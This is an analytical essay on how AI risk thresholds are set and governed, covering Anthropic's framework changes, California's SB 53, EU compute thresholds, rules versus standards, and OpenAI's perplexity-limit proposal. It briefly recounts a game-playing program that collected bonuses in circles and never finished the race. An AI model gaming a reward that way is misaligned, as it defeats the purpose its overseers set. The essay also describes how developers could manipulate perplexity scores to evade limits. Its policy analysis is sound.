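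Other developers publish less that outsiders can use. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published frameworks in December 2025, the totals ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The scores were low partly because frameworks lacked limits on acceptable risk and thresholds for pausing development, and outsiders can't hold a company to a limit it hasn't written down. Because the scores apply only to the documents, a careful company could score badly if its framework lacked detail.

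California's SB 53 has the same weakness. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It also rewards vagueness, because a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures", rather than to halt at a stated score, can hardly break its promise. A developer may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include faster AI research, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document, so the state may have no way to enforce the research threshold.

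International agreement hasn't filled the gap. On 9 November, the day before Anthropic's disclosure, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no common risk limits or deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

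### Company expertise or outside authority

Developers have good reasons to do the measuring themselves. They have the unreleased models, the records of computing power and the staff who know which benchmark results to distrust. Tests also become outdated quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each in time. A regulator would face the same problem. The company's evidence can also be dangerous to publish, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors speed up their own.

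None of this shows that the developer should also decide whether it has crossed the threshold and what happens next. Drug companies run their own trials and keep much of the data confidential, but a regulator sees the results and decides whether the drug can be sold. Governments kept their weapons reviews confidential partly to protect military secrets, and a national AI regulator could do the same to protect commercial secrets.

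Anthropic's own reasoning supports outside authority. It dropped its promise to pause partly because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. If that is true, even an honest developer can't be expected to make the decision well on its own. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. The draft federal proposal that TechSpot described would allow models to be blocked only if they threatened harm above California's figures, so it might not apply to a company whose research was merely speeding up.

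An outside authority could also do harm. It might be slow, lack qualified staff or answer to a government that wants its own companies to win. If it imposed heavy penalties on any company that reported crossing a threshold, companies would have a reason to stop checking whether they had crossed one. Anthropic said its old policy had created the same incentive. Even with a common measure, such as OpenAI's proposal to limit models by how well they predict text, someone would still have to decide who takes the measurement and who acts on the result.

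The most defensible division of responsibility is for developers to run the tests and for an outside body with unredacted access to publish its own finding on whether the company has crossed the threshold. A public authority should then decide on any limit that would work only if competitors faced it too. Developers should stay free to add safeguards before anyone requires them, as Anthropic did in 2025.

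Changes to a threshold's wording need a separate rule. A developer could correct a badly drafted threshold at any time, but would have to report its results under both the old and new wording until the outside body accepted the change. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have cleared up the ambiguity of version 3.0 in April 2026, but it would also have had to tell the public whether Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the question it dropped in February.

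## When is it better to leave a harm standard without a number?

A precise limit, like Anthropic's research threshold, may need rewording whenever an unexpected case turns up. Lawmakers can avoid this by forbidding unreasonable danger in general terms and letting a regulator or court decide later what counts as unreasonable. Legal theorists call the precise limit a rule and the general prohibition a standard.

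### The cost of deciding early or late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two kinds of law in economic terms. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, a court settles much of the content afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver broke it. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to determine the right limit in advance, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging what they did.

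Rules therefore cost less overall than standards when the same kind of case recurs often. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $5,000 per use, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $50,000 per use. The rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $45,000 per use, so it is cheaper after 200 uses. Uses include court cases and every time somebody consults the law before acting.

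Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate choice from when its content is decided. A rule could set one test score for all AI models, or different scores for open weights, public interfaces and vetted customers. The detailed version takes more work to write and follow, but it would restrict fewer harmless models and miss fewer dangerous ones.

A court that decides what "unreasonable danger" means after a disaster is too late for the victims. The prospect of paying damages may not deter the developer enough either, because a company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay at most about a tenth of it. Both problems weigh against relying on a standard for catastrophes, even though their rarity seems to favour one.

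But release decisions are much more common than disasters. If twelve developers each release four models a year and check each one at three stages, together they apply the law 144 times a year. At the invented costs above, a rule would pay for itself in under a year and a half, as long as it still suited the later models.

A regulator can also apply a standard before any harm occurs, as weapons reviewers do, although this takes more work per case than checking a number, and two reviewers may disagree.

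### When a number stops serving its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, explains how rules for new technology go wrong when they rely on proxy measures that fail to serve the rules' purpose. Its title comes from a similar problem in AI research. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming that it would try to win. The program drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

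American export controls on supercomputers worked well at first and then failed. They were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. On average the limit doubled about once a year.

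Raising the limit helped while the only problem was that ordinary computers were getting faster. But in the late 1990s buyers learned to link many ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on the speed of a single machine could stop that, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

The article recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing them regularly, updating them quickly and stating the law's purpose in its text. A statement of purpose can help judges interpret a word. In 1992, Congress imposed royalties on digital recorders, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded music stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court accepted that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the text. An instruction to interpret the definition in line with the law's purpose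 might have changed the result. Such an instruction would help much less with a numerical limit, because the law's purpose doesn't change whether a measurement exceeds the limit.

Quick updating has limits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply. The department's rule restricting the modified chips took effect less than a week after it was announced, but that was in October 2023, a year after the original controls.

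### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens in the training text. Training on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for a model with 100 billion parameters and about 9.6 × 10²⁴ for one with 80 billion.

The first of these models is above the training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act, and the second is just below it. The act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious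 incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers who crossed either threshold had to report to the government, but the order did not ban their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to define a frontier model.

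The main advantage of compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends compute as a first filter, as does the Frontier Model Forum.

As training methods improve, equally capable models can fall below a compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below the American threshold. In three years it will take about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European one too. Meanwhile, cheaper chips push more models with ordinary abilities over both thresholds. As an early example of falling costs, the Institute for Law and AI's article reports that training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

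Specialised models can fall below a compute threshold from the start. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point to models with only millions of parameters that Ukraine's armed forces run on cheap hardware. This shows that a compute threshold can't cover every dangerous use of AI. It is weaker evidence against using a threshold to select general-purpose models for review, since neither the American order nor the EU's rules on systemic risk were written mainly for battlefield software.

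Gupta and Reddie's political argument is stronger. They argue that officials could renegotiate the compute limits whenever commercial priorities changed because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of chips and trained models. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie note that the department didn't discuss which weapons the rule had been meant to prevent.

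One proposal would define AI weaponisation by a system's intended use and effects, as the law of war does with weapons, and apply the definition through regularly updated tests. This would cover a small model that is good at a dangerous task. But part of the definition refers to "a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict", which is no easier to measure than unnecessary suffering. Governments would probably disagree about these tests, as they did about tests that fired bullets into soap.

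The EU corrects for some of the errors caused by its compute threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things, and a developer can ask it to reconsider the designation after six months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

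Designating a model is slower than counting operations, and officials have to notice the model first. A model with open weights could spread widely before they designate it.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended comparing developers' models by a different number, their perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions.

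*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current tools for reading a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

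The proposal is attractive mainly because it could catch dangers nobody has thought of. A capability threshold has to name an ability in advance, such as completing a simulated cyberattack, and testers can miss an ability they aren't looking for. Unlike compute, perplexity also accounts for better training methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions from a third of the computing power, the model's compute score falls by two thirds but its perplexity stays the same.

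But perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches models to solve problems and behave as assistants. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

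In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would leave unaffected. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75.

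If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The limit might slow progress less than that, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into the second stage. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out any jump as large as the original switch to reasoning.

Comparisons between companies also need care because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 700 on a text that one company splits into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their scores are 0.70 and 0.58, so the first model has just reached Pachocki's range while the second has apparently gone far past it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters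 instead solves this, and Ivanov used scores that don't depend on how text is split into tokens.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but smaller changes could be enough. If a symbol occurs once in 1,000 tokens, making the model about ten trillion times less likely to produce it would raise the average loss by 0.03. A developer could then report a loss of 0.72 instead of 0.69 and appear not to have reached the range, while the model kept almost all of its useful ability.

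In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to the proposal and published the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so a limit could move progress into a riskier part of training.

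Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using. If someone then relaxed or broke the limit, progress could be very fast. They still support the idea as one part of a wider agreement, because it would gain time and its users could correct the measure as problems emerged. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki didn't name one.

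The milestone for crossing the limit has no number either. A perplexity score can determine when people must discuss whether a new monitoring tool is good enough to count as a successor to the current ones, but somebody would still have to make that judgment.

### The case for precise limits

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues the opposite about proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. A law that defines the banned system by its outcome can't be enforced in time, because extinction leaves nobody to enforce it. Ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague words because society survives a wrong verdict. The lawyer also expects companies to exploit vague wording as multinationals exploit tax law, obeying the text while avoiding most of what it was meant to achieve.

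The lawyer proposes banning measurable precursors, with liability regardless of intent. The model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as zero yield for nuclear tests, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The lawyer warns that without work to define such precursors, policymakers will default to compute thresholds.

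The argument is convincing for laws that take effect only after a disaster, but it doesn't rule out general wording that a reviewer applies beforehand. The essay also overstates the role of the nuclear figures. Inspectors use the quantities of plutonium and uranium to plan how quickly they must be able to detect missing material, and countries can lawfully hold far more under inspection. The missile figures come from export guidelines, under which governments presume they should refuse a sale. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but doesn't define "nuclear weapon".

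Nuclear arms control therefore combines a broad prohibition with numbers that officials use to decide when to look closely. The lawyer's illustrations for AI, such as autonomous replication and systematic deception, would need the same kind of supporting detail. For example, an evaluator would have to know how many deceptive answers in how many attempts count as "systematic".

### Combining numbers with judgement

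A rough number works best when it only opens a review. Suppose that 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a low compute threshold selects 30 models, including all 5. If the threshold were a ban, it would block 25 harmless models. If it instead triggered a $1 million review of each model, the reviews would cost $30 million and cover all 5 dangerous models. Raising the threshold to select only 8 models, 4 of them dangerous, would save $22 million but leave one dangerous model unreviewed. A threshold for review should therefore be lower than a threshold for a ban, as long as reviewers have the staff to handle the cases and the power to act on what they find.

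A rebuttable presumption works well when a proxy is right about most models but has recognisable exceptions. The developer bears the burden of proof, but the regulator needs enough expertise to check the developer's argument, or well-funded companies will win exemptions they don't deserve. The regulator also needs a power like the EU's to designate models below the threshold, since no developer will volunteer that its small model is unusually dangerous.

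A list that officials can update suits dangers that appear one at a time and are easy to describe once found. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members added that family of chemicals to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. The attack was already illegal, because the convention also forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. An AI regulator could similarly maintain a list of tests and scores that trigger safeguards, but if an update took 27 months, as it did for Novichok agents, developers might release several generations of models in that time.

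The convention's general ban also follows the last design, in which a broad duty supports the specific limits. Traffic law works the same way. Someone driving at 50 miles per hour in thick fog can be guilty of dangerous driving even where the limit is 55. For AI, the law could require every developer above a compute or capability threshold to take set precautions, and forbid any developer to release a model that it has good reason to think would cause a catastrophe. This design suits cases where a number is easy to evade and a single failure would do great harm. Its drawback is that companies could no longer be sure that staying below the number protects them, which would make planning harder for careful companies as well as evasive ones.

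Leaving out the number makes sense when the harm has to be weighed against a benefit that nobody can measure, as in the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons review. It also makes sense when every available proxy is easy to evade, because a company that meets a bad limit can present its compliance as proof of safety. In both situations, someone with access to the evidence and the authority to refuse has to examine each case before release. That is feasible while a few dozen of the most capable models appear each year. If hundreds of developers were releasing equally dangerous models, a regulator would need a number to decide which to examine first.
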